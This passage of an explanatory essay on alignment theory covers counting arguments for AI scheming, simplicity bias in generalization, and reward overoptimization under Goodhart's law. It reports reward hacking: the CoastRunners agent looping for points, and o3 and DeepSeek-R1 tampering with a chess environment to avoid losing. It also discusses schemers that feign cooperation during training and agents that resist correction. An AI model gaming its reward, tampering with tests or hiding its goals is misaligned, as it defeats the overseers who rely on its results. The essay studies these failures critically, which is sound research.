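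In the same discussion, another commenter asked what counting adds once simpler goals are given more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, yet 0.6 is a very good estimate. A defender of the counting argument answered that most of the weight falls on goals people would not want under every reasonable weighting they could think of. They may be right, but nobody in the exchange derived a weighting from an actual training procedure.

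The dispute resumed on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 with a post about Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord across the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

- 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints on the circle,
- 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it,
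- 1/4 if one picks a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. According to the post, a "random" AI goal is likewise undefined until someone specifies how to pick it, and counting goals can distort the space of possible systems, much as a flat map can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

One participant replied that nearly every way of spreading probability over goals gives very little to goals compatible with human happiness. The post's author answered that this is still a counting argument, applied to ways of spreading probability instead of to goals. For example, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, yet evolution readily produces smart animals with legs. The participant agreed that the outcome depends almost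 entirely on the details of pretraining and later training, and gave illustrative numbers in which these details raised the chance of a friendly system from practically zero to about 50%. Both accepted that counting provides some evidence, but the author thought it should count for less the further it is removed from how developers train real systems.

That qualification greatly weakens the argument. Evolution can select for legs because they repeatedly affect whether an animal survives. Training can likewise select for helpful behavior that developers can observe. Byrnes's case is the exception, because a schemer's behavior looks just as good while it cooperates. But neither the count nor the memorization parallel gives a probability that training will produce a schemer.

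### The missing theorem about simple functions

Several of these arguments rely on the assumptions that training tends to produce simple functions and that simple functions generalize well. Sterkenburg and colleagues examined the second assumption in August 2026. The classical guarantee that training error will be close to true risk depends on the capacity of a whole family of functions. It holds just as well for a small family in which every function is complicated. A short formula can also describe a family of unlimited capacity. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but with the right α they can match any pattern of signs on suitably placed points.

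Sterkenburg and colleagues considered two possible exceptions. Norm-based bounds use the trained network's norm to select a family of functions, but the resulting guarantee is about that family. The compression bounds that Wilson relies on do apply to individual functions, but they are useful only if the function that fits the data has a short description in a language chosen beforehand. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the explanation then depends on assuming that functions with short descriptions will fit the data.

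The theorem that Wilson emphasizes partly fills this gap. Once a language is fixed, the theorem limits the true risk of any function that has a short description in that language and fits enough examples exactly, whatever the distribution. But the same guarantee holds for a language in which bizarre functions have the shortest descriptions. The bound is strong when a function that had high weight in advance fits the data well, but the theorem doesn't explain why functions that people find simple should be the ones that fit.

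This weakens the case for expecting mesa-optimizers and schemers. Hubinger's inference holds only if the same preference that improves test error would also favor a compact search procedure. Byrnes compares the lengths of "the goal is" and "the goal is helpfulness" in English, but a trained network may represent helpfulness very compactly after reading billions of sentences about helping people. Neither argument can show which goal is simpler without a description language taken from the network itself.

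Belrose and Pope's optimistic argument also has limits. They say that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way people want. The evidence comes from tasks on which people can check the answers, and no theorem extends it to a system's goals in untested situations. Even a perfect classical theorem about generalization would cover only new draws from the training distribution, and a schemer could do well on all of them.

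Sterkenburg and colleagues describe three assumptions that could fill the gap: that the world is simple, that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns to find, or that particular domains have structures that suit particular networks. They present the third as something of a retreat because it gives up on a general principle. As some support for it, they cite work arguing that standard ReLU networks have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images and a less suitable one for data in tables. If good generalization depends on such matches between network and domain, success with photographs is weak evidence about an AI's goals.

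### Fitting labels and maximizing a reward

The comparison with overfitting treats training as fitting data, but developers also train advanced models to earn reward. When they fit a model to numerical labels, the best output at each training input is the label, which somebody supplied in advance, and further optimization can't improve on it. Reward training instead maximizes the average of r(x, f(x)), where r scores the model's output f(x) on input x. The best output is whichever one scores highest, and it may be something nobody anticipated. A global training optimum can therefore involve extreme behavior on the training inputs themselves, which exact fitting of sensible labels rules out.

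Developers often train a second network on human judgments to supply the score r. Even if this reward model overfits benignly, its error is only guaranteed to be small on average, for outputs like those that people judged. A search for the highest score tends to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly, much as an attacker finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a system draws n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For 9,999 answers in 10,000, the reward equals the answer's true value, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 in 10,000 exploits a flaw and gets a reward of 100, although its true value is −10.

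| Answers drawn | Expected reward of the chosen answer | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 64.6 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | −10.0 |

Beyond a certain point, more search keeps raising the reward but makes the chosen answers worse, even though the reward is exactly right for 99.99% of possible answers. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. If the reward's errors also followed a bell curve, independent of the true values and with the same spread, the expected true value of the chosen answer would always be half its reward and would keep rising with n.

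Developers usually limit the search by penalizing departures from the model's original behavior. Belrose and Pope compare this to Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. In the example, the flawed answer has about a 1.5% probability at β = 20 and 69% at β = 10. The stronger penalty suppresses the flawed answer but also limits the improvement in ordinary answers to 0.05.

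Real systems behave in similar ways. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) recall an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. They also mention that language models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, when told to beat a chess program, often tampered with the game environment once they inferred that they could not win legally.

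Belrose and Pope use an imaginary hospital system to argue that such optimization need not lead to scheming. The system generates N operating plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice suit. If N is very large, they expect the system to choose something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They see no reason for it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital, because a classifier trained on past cases would not give that plan an especially good score. This is a reasonable point about scheming, but in their example more optimization still causes an extreme failure, since the hospital never operates.

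An agent's actions also affect the data it sees later. A wrong turn changes what a robot sees afterward, whereas misclassifying a photograph does not change the next one. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and each mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, 63% of its 100-step tasks will leave the conditions in which the 1% rate applied. Recommendation systems similarly change the tastes of the people whose choices they predict. The theorems on benign overfitting assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, so they do not cover either case. An agent that keeps training while it acts can also benefit from this effect by learning from the situations its mistakes create.

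Maier and colleagues question whether training reaches its objective at all. They divide the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into three parts:

1. optimization error, because the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to its data;
2. estimation error, because the data are a finite and imperfect sample of real conditions;
3. approximation error, because the network cannot express every function.

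All three occur in practice, so they conclude that a trained model almost surely does not satisfy its objective, however well developers specify it. They use "objective" to mean the expected loss in real use. Their claim is compatible with the interpolation experiments, because zero training loss is the optimum of a different objective, the loss on the training data.

They also state that none of the three errors can be negative, but the first can be. Stopping training before a model reaches its best fit to the training data can improve its performance on new data, as it did for Rice's adversarially trained networks, and so bring the model closer to what its developers want.

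Their argument for danger combines these errors with recent theorems on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi and colleagues. For several families of distributions, the effect of optimizing a measured substitute for the true goal depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the discrepancy between the two. Optimization remains useful if they are more common in the goal. If they are sufficiently more common in the discrepancy, further optimization makes things worse, and in some cases the loss has no limit. Strong pressure toward high scores is enough to cause this, even if the system never reaches the optimum.

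Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects the measured objective leaves out. As with the counting argument, knowing how many ways a discrepancy could grow is not enough to know how often training leads to them, or how large the discrepancy becomes compared with the goal. Their argument for loss of human control also assumes that capable agents will seek resources and resist correction, which the theorems do not establish.

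They call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems, since nobody can calculate in advance the point at which more optimization starts to do harm. When a model is trained to fit labels, developers can find that point by checking its error during training on held-out examples with trusted labels. When a model is trained on a reward, the equivalent check is to have people judge new outputs during training. This works only while those people can tell a good output from one that merely earns a high score.
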